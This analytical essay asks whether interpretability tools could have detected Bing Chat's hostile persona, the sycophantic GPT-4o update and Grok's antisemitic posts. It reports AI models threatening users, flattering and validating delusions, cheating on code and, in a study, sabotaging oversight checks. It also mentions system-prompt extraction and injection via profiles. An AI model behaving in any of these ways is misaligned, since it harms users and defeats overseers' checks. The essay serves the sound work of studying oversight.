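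Microsoft's executives described the behaviour as something only a public trial could reveal. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said the company had not expected people to hold hours-long personal conversations with a search engine, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote on 19 February that a year of trials across several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints. Scott may have been right about the lab, since a user in India found the fault, but that user reported it to Microsoft before the launch.

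### Why did Bing turn hostile?

Neither company appears to have published an experiment that separates the possible causes, so every explanation is partly conjecture.

The best-supported explanation for the hostility is too little post-training. There is good, though anonymous, evidence of OpenAI's warning, which roughly described what then happened, but this does not prove that missing training caused the hostility. Some commentators concluded that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human ratings altogether. This is doubtful, because at some stage Microsoft had hundreds of workers choose between pairs of replies from its version of GPT-4. It is unclear how much of that training went into the model it launched in February.

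Microsoft offered two other explanations: very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. Microsoft had the logs, so its view deserves some weight, but it presented this as a belief and did not publish a test. Mirroring explains Bing's arguments with users better than it explains Roose's conversation. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave him sensible advice, then declared its love again. Session length could explain Roose's two-hour conversation, but not von Hagen's exchange, which was apparently short.

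The turn limit does not show that long conversations caused the outbursts either. Public outbursts became rarer after Microsoft imposed it, but at around the same time Microsoft also made Bing refuse questions about its feelings and about Sydney, so nobody can tell from outside which change made them rarer.

The system prompt is the remaining possible cause. Users extracted it within days of the launch, and Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine. It identified the model as the chat mode of Bing and instructed it not to disclose the name Sydney. It is a reasonable guess that these instructions made the model defensive, because Bing told von Hagen that its rules were "more important than not harming you". Search results may also have contributed, since Bing's hostility toward O'Brien and von Hagen drew on what they or others had published about it.

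These causes could easily have worked together, but which one dominated matters to an inspector. A tendency that weak post-training left in the weights might show up in many kinds of conversation. Hostility that depended on the system prompt and search results would appear only in the deployed configuration, and some of the articles that triggered Bing's hostility did not exist until after the launch.

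### A hostility probe in January 2023

Only a probe had a real chance of flagging the persona in early 2023. Circuit analysis could explain one grammatical skill in a tiny model, and the logit lens would have produced single words that someone had to interpret. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.7 trillion parameters, roughly 150 times as many as the largest models in the truth-probe research of December 2022. That size would have made the engineering awkward but still possible, since a probe needs only one layer's activations.

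Getting access to the model would have been harder. OpenAI had the weights. The Wall Street Journal reported that only a select few teams at Microsoft could see them, and that most employees had to treat OpenAI's models like any other vendor's product. Microsoft had Bing's system prompt, its search results and the complaints from India. So an inspector at OpenAI might have examined the model without that material, and most people working on Bing could not look inside the model. The companies could have solved this by cooperating, but someone would have had to consider the probe worth arranging.

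Hostility was an obvious thing to look for, even without Gupta's complaint. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after launch, because Tay was posting racist and sexist messages.

The probe also needed labelled examples. Researchers had already published large collections of insulting online comments, but a probe trained on those learns to recognise insults in text the model reads. Microsoft needed to know whether the assistant was about to write one. Bing would often have to read insults from angry users and web pages and still answer politely.

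Suppose the inspector collects 100 conversations that end in a hostile reply and 100 that end in a civil one. If Bing tends to mirror its users, perhaps 90 of the hostile replies follow a rude user, compared with 10 of the civil ones. A probe that detects only the user's rudeness would then classify 180 of the 200 conversations correctly. Despite this 90% accuracy, it would flag every civil reply to a rude user and miss Bing's hostile replies to polite users. To prevent this, the inspector needs equal numbers of all four combinations of rude or polite user and hostile or civil reply. On that set, the same probe would be right only half the time.

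Hostile replies to polite users would have been the hardest training examples to obtain. Staff could have invented some, but a probe that reads the model before it starts replying has to be trained on labels based on what the model itself then writes. Staff would therefore have needed examples of Sydney's own outbursts, and anyone who had collected enough of them to train the probe would already have known about the problem.

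The choice of test conversations mattered more than the choice of tool. If a fraction p of conversations turn hostile, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% at n ≈ 3/p. Mehdi said there were a handful of hostile cases out of what had become a million tester previews. If that meant ten in a million, a tester sampling ordinary conversations would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding a hostile one. The true rate was probably higher, because most people who get a hostile reply don't report it to the press. If the tester instead chose arguments like Gupta's, and one in 50 turned hostile, about 150 would be enough for the same chance.

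The same arithmetic applies to a probe, but a probe could shorten the search. A conversation might bring the model close to hostility and still produce a civil reply, because the software picks each word partly at random. Someone reading that transcript would see nothing wrong, while a good probe might give a high reading.

The best argument that a probe would have caught the fault is that it might have shown the model leaning towards hostility in the testers' conversations, which were shorter and tamer than those of users, before anyone had pushed it far enough to produce an insult. A probe could also have given more weight to Gupta's complaint, a single forum post that was easy to dismiss as a hoax or a fluke, by showing the same internal pattern in hundreds of arguments.

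However, Microsoft could have drawn much the same chart without looking inside the model. It could have taken Gupta's conversation, generated 150 replies at each step and had people or a text classifier count the insults. This would have required no access to the weights, no set of past outbursts and no new research. The replies in the complaint were blatantly hostile, and Microsoft could have started by searching the Indian logs for the word "doomed". There is also little reason to think that a result from a new and unproven tool would have delayed the launch, since OpenAI's plain advice reportedly did not.

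The answer for January 2023 is no, with high confidence. A probe could have met the first two of the five conditions with some effort, but it would have met the third only if the inspector had thought to run long or quarrelsome conversations in Bing's full configuration. Whether its signal would have stood out from ordinary rudeness is unknown, because nobody had used such a probe as a release check and there was no agreed threshold. The probe fails most clearly on the fifth condition, because reading the transcripts was easier and would have revealed more. It is less certain that the probe would have failed technically, since an inspector who replayed Gupta's conversation could quite possibly have got a high reading.

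### With the methods of late 2023

If Microsoft had launched the same product in November 2023, a month after Zou and colleagues described representation engineering, the inspector could have started without a collection of outbursts. They could have written 100 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model to answer as an assistant that despises the user and the other telling it to answer as one that respects the user. They could then have derived a direction from these pairs and steered the model with it to test whether the direction produced hostility.

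The inspector could then have tested the explanations for Bing's behaviour against each other by running eight versions of one conversation, covering every combination of three factors: a rude or polite user, a disputed point raised after 3 or 20 turns, and Bing's system prompt present or absent. If the reading along the hostility direction rises with the number of turns even when the user is polite, conversation length has an effect beyond the model mirroring the user's tone. If the reading falls when the system prompt is removed, the instructions are part of the cause. Microsoft would have learned which fix to try, instead of changing several things at once.

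But this mostly helps explain a fault that somebody has already noticed. The inspector still has to think of hostility and choose the conversations. Steering is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that never insults anyone in normal use may do so if an inspector steers it hard enough. And in the eight-way comparison, Microsoft could again have counted insults in the replies, though it would have had to generate more replies.

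The answer for late 2023 is therefore still no, with fairly high confidence, although inspection would by then have helped with the repair. The objection is that the direction could have guided the search for bad conversations. An automated tester could try many possible next messages, keep whichever one raised the reading most, and repeat. This might have led to a hostile exchange that no human tester would have thought to try, and the discovery would then have been due to inspection. The idea is reasonable, but it depends on the reading staying meaningful over a long conversation, which nobody had shown for a commercial chatbot in 2023.

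### With the methods of 2024

By June 2024, an inspector using sparse autoencoders might have found Sydney without looking for hostility. OpenAI had built one for GPT-4, the model family behind Bing Chat. The inspector could have asked Sydney mild questions like those Templeton and colleagues put to Claude, then read the labels of the features that stood out. If these included resentment or wounded pride in a civil conversation, the inspector would have had a reason to try provoking Sydney.

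But these features would also have been easy to over-interpret. Those questions had also activated ominous features in Claude, which was not threatening its users. An inspector could not use a list of sinister labels to tell a model with a hostile persona from one trained on a lot of science fiction about chatbots. The inspector would need a well-behaved model related to Sydney for comparison. OpenAI went on training GPT-4 and released a better-behaved version in March 2023, so an inspector at the company in 2024 could have compared the two, and from late that year could have used a crosscoder to do it. In January 2023, there may not have been any such version.

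OpenAI trained its dictionary on passages of about 50 words, while some of Bing's worst behaviour came after an hour or more of conversation. An SAE can still process an activation from late in a long chat, but if the persona depends on a pattern that only builds up over many turns, the dictionary may have no feature for it.

Inspection with the tools of 2024 might have flagged the persona but probably would not have, and confidence in this judgement is low. The reason to think it might have is that Sydney's hostility seems to have been a broad pattern of behaviour, not a set of unrelated errors. Gupta's exchange, the argument about the date and the threat to von Hagen involved different users and subjects, yet the tone is recognisably the same. If Sydney had a feature like the misaligned persona that OpenAI researchers later found in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, that feature might have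 been weakly active from the first few messages, long before the insults began. A comparison with the better-trained GPT-4 could then have put it near the top of the list.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Outsiders never had Sydney's weights, and in August 2024 Microsoft removed the last setting that let users reach the old model. OpenAI or Microsoft could run the comparison today if either kept a copy.

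## Would the tools of spring 2025 have flagged the GPT-4o update?

Inspection was much more likely to catch the problem with the GPT-4o update than the problems with Bing Chat. OpenAI had the weights, the previous version for comparison, and researchers who published a detailed inspection of GPT-4o less than eight weeks after the launch. The flattery was also so common that OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of finishing the rollout.

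### How the update got through

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its fuller account, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the changes' effects.

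A small change in a reward's weight can reverse which behaviour training reinforces. Suppose a candid reply to a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66, and training makes candour more likely. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

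In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings, and that this reward was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the reply. Thumbs ratings work this way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024) had already described simulated experiments in which models trained on user feedback learned manipulative ways to earn good ratings. It warned that standard evaluations might not detect this behavior.

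OpenAI's own evaluations did not flag the update. The offline results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

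Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. A New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported a clearer warning. As summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the A/B test came back more often. If this is right, OpenAI had already detected the fault, and looking inside the model would only have confirmed it.

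OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The restored version also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI didn't mention inspecting the model's internals in either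 of its accounts.

### What was there to look for in April?

Researchers had already found sycophancy inside several models. In December 2023 Rimsky and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 models towards and away from it. By June 2024 Anthropic had found the "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4. That December, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used a linear probe to build a reward that penalised sycophancy. Generating several replies and keeping the one that scored best on this reward made the model's feedback less sycophantic.

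OpenAI could therefore have built a sycophancy probe for GPT-4o before the update. Training examples would have been much easier to get than examples of Sydney's outbursts, because staff could have asked GPT-4o to flatter someone and then to give the same person honest advice.

Testers would still have had to decide what counted as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't cover how the April update flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes later research that separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise inside models, and sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. A probe for one kind could miss another. The same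 paper reports no usable direction for giving in to pushback in either of two small models, so a direction that works in one model may have no useful counterpart in another.

### OpenAI's inspection of GPT-4o

The best evidence of what OpenAI could have done comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which investigates the cause of a strange effect known as emergent misalignment. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it had started giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

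Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave every copy 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. Another GPT-4o graded the replies for malicious intent. Copies trained on correct answers behaved well, but those trained on bad health advice gave malicious replies about 60% of the time. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

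To find out what had changed, the researchers used model diffing, with an SAE of 2.1 million features trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ranked the features by how much their activity on the 44 prompts had risen, then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They retested the 40 features that produced the most malicious replies to find the greatest steering strength that made no more than 10% of replies incoherent. They kept the best ten features.

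The most powerful of these features ranked only tenth. In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o with it raised the rate of malicious replies from zero to 57%. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the copy trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

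The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated the misaligned copies from the well-behaved ones without error. Even one prompt was usually enough, although the 44 evaluation prompts worked better than unrelated instructions. The researchers had picked the feature for its effect on some of the same copies, which makes this result less impressive. It shows that bad advice in many fields strengthened the same feature, but it doesn't show how often the feature would raise a false alarm on an ordinary product update.

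The more useful result for a release check came from mixing good and bad training data. When only 5% of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the replies to the 44 prompts showed no misalignment. Those replies turned mildly malicious only when bad answers reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, so the internal measurement gave earlier warning than the behavioural test.

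In a similar case, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. It scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a copy trained on honest solutions. In scenarios that gave it a chance to remove safety checks, the cheating copy sabotaged oversight 46% of the time, compared with 23% for the honest copy. The feature would have given the inspector good reason to worry, but it took another behavioural test to establish what was wrong.

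The feature could also fail to activate strongly when something was wrong. Some copies fine-tuned on human-written text gave a few malicious replies, mostly mixed with incoherent ones, but the toxic persona feature's activation hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think these copies had a different fault. That is a fair explanation, but sycophancy is also a different fault, so the feature might have missed it too.

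The researchers acknowledged that their setting had helped them. They knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, a grader could recognise it easily, and the fine-tuning was so short and narrow that the fault was likely to be among the biggest changes. To see how they would have done without knowing the fault, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An inspector reading 100 labels could have noticed these features, but the researchers did not know whether the inspector could then show which features caused harm without already having a test for that harm.

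The researchers also trained a different model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. But they ran their SAE comparisons only on copies of GPT-4o that had learned from written examples, whereas the April update used reinforcement learning.

### Did later studies look at sycophancy itself?

The closest work is Dupre la Tour and Mossing's December 2025 study of a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs. They did not name the model, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was related to the April update.

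Their result casts doubt on finding sycophancy by reading feature labels. The provocative-language feature at the top of their list was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and its most closely associated words included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it increased undesirable validation by 40%, yet someone scanning the list for flattery would probably have skipped it. The connection makes some sense in hindsight, because encouraging someone's grievances takes heated language.

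An inspector might also have needed to check which features training had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* returned to the models trained on bad advice and examined the features that had become less active. The one that fell most was normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Turning it back up brought malicious replies below 1% in every misaligned model the study tested. Sycophancy could likewise appear as a loss of candour, even if no feature for flattery became more active. OpenAI's summary of the June study had suggested monitoring features for candour and helpfulness to make sure they stayed active.

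### A check on the April update

Suppose that on the Tuesday before launch, an inspector at OpenAI had run the candidate and the current version on the same 10,000 conversations, read a sycophancy probe on both, and ranked the SAE features by how much they had changed.

The check meets the first condition, that a workable tool existed, because OpenAI could easily have built a probe. It is less certain that an SAE for GPT-4o was ready in April, since the June paper does not give a date for the one it used.

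It also meets the second fairly comfortably. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so an inspector could easily have thought to look for it, and the ranking did not depend on anyone doing so.

The third condition was suitable conversations, and these were plentiful. If one reply in 20 had become sycophantic, a random sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one. A tester might have needed hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations to see the Sydney behaviour. The inspector would have had to include conversations in which people asked about their plans, writing and feelings, as well as factual questions. They should also have left memory on for some conversations, because OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

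The June experiments help least with the fourth condition, that the signal would have stood out from harmless variation. All their bad training examples pushed the model the same way, but the April update mixed new data, memory and several rewards, so hundreds of features might have moved for harmless reasons. Suppose the average activity of a praise feature rises by 30%. If its activity varies between conversations by about twice its average, we could measure the rise to within about 3 percentage points using 10,000 conversations, which would rule out chance as the explanation. But if earlier, harmless updates moved the same feature by up to 25%, a 30% rise is hardly alarming. More conversations would not help, because the uncertainty is about how much updates normally change the model.

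Reinforcement learning might have made the signal clearer. A rating carries far less information than a written answer, so training on ratings may mostly strengthen something the model can already do, such as pleasing people. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that broad misalignment may be easy to reach in o3-mini because the model already represents it. If GPT-4o's training worked this way, the thumbs reward could have greatly strengthened one existing feature. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparison that tests it on sycophancy.

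The inspector would also have had trouble convincing colleagues that the change was bad. OpenAI wanted a more engaging personality, and trial users liked the new one. A chart showing more praise and warmth would have looked like proof that the update had worked.

A better check would have compared how each version reacts to good and bad ideas. Suppose a user describes either a sensible savings plan or a reckless one, and the inspector reads the praise feature just before the reply begins. In the old version, the feature averages 4 for the sensible plan and 1 for the reckless one. A version that had only become warmer might average 5 and 2, which keeps the gap at 3. If the candidate averages 5 and 4, the gap has shrunk to 1, and the model is about to praise the reckless plan almost as much as the sensible one.

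The inspector should measure the praise feature before each version writes its reply. If the inspector measures it on the versions' own replies, a high reading mostly means that the replies contain praise, which anyone could see by reading them.

With a comparison like this, a probe for sycophancy would probably have flagged the update. This is only moderately certain, because the probe might have tracked the wrong kind of sycophancy and the old version was already rather sycophantic. The ranking alone might also have flagged it, but this is closer to a guess, because flattery-related features could easily have been lost among the other changes, and the most important one might have had a label that nobody connected with flattery.

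### Would a simple behavioural test have been enough?

Inspection does badly on the fifth condition, as it did for Bing, because the inspector could have sent both versions the sensible and reckless plans and had people grade the replies. A sceptical manager could also have read those replies.

Researchers had published a similar test long before April. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* measured sycophancy by asking a model for feedback on poems, first with no hint of the user's opinion, then after the user said they liked the poem, and again after they said they disliked it. The test counts how often each opinion makes the feedback more positive. The two percentages should be similar for a candid model, while a completely sycophantic one would score 100% when the user likes the poem and 0% when they dislike it. OpenAI could easily have run this test on both versions of GPT-4o.

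By August 2025 OpenAI had its own sycophancy test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Some of the improvement on the test may reflect training aimed at the test itself, since OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward. The GPT-4o tested was the version in use that summer, and the system card gives no score for the withdrawn April update. The results therefore show that OpenAI could measure sycophancy from replies alone, but not how badly the April update would have scored.

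Behavioural tests can also miss sycophancy. syco-bench, a public benchmark, measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, favours ideas presented as the user's, and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on these four tests are only weakly related, so OpenAI could have chosen one that the update passed. A high score also means little by itself. A study described in Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* found sycophancy in 56.71% of its interactions with ChatGPT, but it also covered cases in which agreeing with the user was correct. Comparing the new version with the old one on the same questions is more useful.

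In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote that the company had not run the right tests, but asked what those tests would have shown. His later work suggests that they could have shown a good deal. In May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT began encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the world's fate was in his hands, and this went on for weeks. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler analysed more than a million words of the episode and found that OpenAI's own safety tools, which needed only the text, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. That October, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

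The best argument for inspection is that OpenAI's testers correctly sensed a problem but had no measurement to support them. Lambert argues that AI researchers instinctively trust measurements over gut feelings, so a chart might have persuaded OpenAI when the testers' unease did not. But the poem test would also have produced a score, and more quickly.

The tools of spring 2025 could probably have flagged the update, but OpenAI did not need them to catch it. The company had already discussed sycophancy, written a rule against it and, if the New York Times is right, heard staff complain about it in this model. Inspection would have had a real advantage if nobody at OpenAI had thought of sycophancy, because a ranking of changed features might then have given staff the idea to test for it.

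## Could inspecting the model have caught Grok's extremist posts?

Inspecting Grok's weights would probably not have caught the antisemitic posts of July 2025 because, according to xAI, the update that led to them did not change the weights. A simple test of the whole system before the update went live would very likely have caught them.

### What happened in 2025

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. According to VentureBeat, xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said he wished the employee had asked him "before pushing the change".

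At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a "24/7 monitoring team", SpaceDaily reported. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month. xAI did not make clear whether the same change caused this, according to The Decoder (2025).

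There is little reason to doubt xAI's explanation of Grok's "white genocide" replies, because researchers reproduced the replies. They instructed Grok, in text placed before users' questions, to treat the claims as true. Grok then answered questions about baseball statistics and HBO's name changes with the same propaganda, according to an article on State of Digital Publishing.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". An update that weekend told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that prepares Grok's input. The change restored old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, to reply like a human and not to fear offending "people who are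 politically correct".

The next day Grok singled out the surname Steinberg with the phrase "every damn time", and named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI switched off Grok's replies 16 hours after the change.

xAI released Grok 4, a new model, that same week. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). If a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and could come back with "MechaHitler", which had become a meme. xAI added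 lines to the prompt to stop both habits, as Willison (2025) recorded.

### Later incidents

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reported that the post had a million views and was still online when Paris prosecutors added it to an investigation of X. PBS reported that Grok later retracted it.

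In August 2026, users planted text in their X profiles that led Grok to repeat a false accusation against Musk and call for his killing, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). As of early December 2026, Grok does not appear to have posted antisemitic content on the scale of July 2025 again.

### Was the model to blame?

xAI's apology described the cause of the July posts as "independent of the underlying language model", in words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprinted. The company had some evidence for this. Its engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the bad replies stop, and traced the behaviour to three passages. These had led Grok to put engaging the user above its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the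 thread, according to the statement in Engadget.

In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi pointed out that the private version of Grok also seems to have behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. That fits xAI's explanation if the two versions shared the same weights, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

Musk later cast doubt on the claim that the model had nothing to do with the posts. He first blamed a "system prompt regression", PC Gamer reported. But on 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was discussing how hard it was to make Grok neither "woke" nor a "mechahitler", so this was not a finding about the 16 hours.

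Other critics doubted that a few lines of instructions could do so much. thezvi was very confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and presumed that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. But thezvi wrote this before xAI's apology, so he did not address the passages that xAI later blamed. An instruction to copy the tone of a neo-Nazi's post is much more dangerous than permission to be politically incorrect.

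The timing is a better reason for doubt. After the 4 July announcement, Grok told users that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and that critics accused them of subversion. If these replies came before the late-night change of 7 July, as they seem to have, that change cannot explain everything. But the replies could have come from the weekend's new prompt or the sources Grok was retrieving, so they do not prove that the weights caused them.

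### The same weights with different instructions

Write θ for the model's weights and c for everything the software puts in front of the model, including the system prompt, the thread, any search results and the user's profile. Every activation depends on both:

a = f(θ, c)

If xAI is right that the 7 July update did not change Grok's weights θ, comparing the model before and after the update by model diffing would have shown nothing. On the same text, f(θ, c) − f(θ, c) is zero for every feature. To detect the update's effect, an inspector had to keep the weights fixed and measure f(θ, c′) − f(θ, c), where c′ contains the restored instructions. This inspection of the deployed configuration uses the same probes and sparse autoencoders, but it requires access to the code that assembles the input.

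Instructions can change a model's character a great deal. 404 Media found that xAI used prompts to create personas for Grok, including a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist".

Other people's posts can also affect Grok's replies. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests to Grok on X from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies in existing threads. An inspector who tested only standalone questions would therefore have covered about a fifth of the public account's activity, and would have left out the threads where following the tone-matching instruction meant matching hateful posts.

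### Does a model that tips so easily have a visible flaw?

The best reply to this argument is that a sound model should not praise Hitler just because someone told it to match the tone of a conversation. If Grok's weights made it unusually easy to prompt into hateful replies, an inspector might have found that weakness while its replies were still civil.

xAI's ablations cannot settle this, because they changed the instructions and kept the model the same. They show that the instructions were needed to set this model off, but not whether another model would have resisted them. Suppose xAI took 1,000 threads containing extremist posts and ran them through an earlier Grok and the July one, each with the old and the new instructions, and counted the hateful replies:

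| | Instructions before 7 July | Restored instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Grok | 0 | 2 |
| July Grok | 1 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, removing the restored instructions would stop nearly all of the July model's hateful replies, as xAI reported. But the same instructions would produce 20 times as many hateful replies in the July model as in the earlier one, so recent training would be a major cause. If the earlier model also gave 40 hateful replies, recent training would not be the cause. The next step would be to give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If they gave few or no hateful replies, the weakness would be specific to Grok, and perhaps an old one. xAI does not appear to have published either comparison.

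Even a real weakness might not be visible inside the model. To show that it was, an inspector would have to measure several models under harmless instructions, predict which would turn hateful under the July instructions, and then test those predictions. One possible measure is how hard the inspector has to steer a model towards a hateful persona before its replies change. The toxic persona feature gave early warning in GPT-4o, but only of changes that OpenAI had made by training. Nobody seems to have shown that such a feature can predict how an unchanged model will react to new instructions.

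Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a better candidate for a disposition that inspecting the model could have found. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced one of these searches on the first attempt and found nothing in the system prompt that asked for it. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that the model took "Who do you support?" to mean "Who does xAI's leadership support?", according to Fast Company Middle East. This fits another of Willison's tests, in which asking whom "one" should support produced a long comparison and no search for Musk. An activation oracle might have helped to test Ringer's explanation, but none existed that July. Detecting the habit didn't require one, because Grok 4's visible reasoning mentioned Musk by name.

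### Checking the model after training

xAI could have inspected Grok each time it finished training a version. This check could not have fired during the 16 hours, because the event that set them off was a code change and not a training run. Nor could it have caught the May replies, which came from an order that the model simply followed.

If the critics are right about fine-tuning, an inspection in early July might have shown that Grok had become easier to push into extremist posts. Confidence in this is low because nobody outside xAI knows what training took place. Inspection was most likely to help with Grok 4, where it could have caught the searches for Musk. It could not have caught the surname problem, because the "MechaHitler" meme was not yet on the web when xAI was training Grok 4. Grok made the name famous only the day before Grok 4's scheduled release.

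### Checking every change to the configuration

The second check could run just before a new prompt or piece of code goes live. The July posts were easiest to stop at this point, and the simplest version of the check does not involve any AI. Software teams routinely use snapshot tests, which save a program's approved output and raise an alert when the output changes. xAI could have saved the complete text that its software sent to the model for a few sample posts. The test would then have flagged the restored instructions on the evening of 7 July as several lines that nobody had approved.

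The test has to cover the assembled text, not just the prompt file. xAI was publishing its prompts by July, but an X user quoted by thezvi noticed that Grok's answers had changed while the published prompts stayed the same. Every prompt also has to pass the test before release, with no way for staff to skip it. xAI had a review process in May, and someone got around it. If the servers had run only prompts with a recorded approval, that person would have needed a colleague's agreement.

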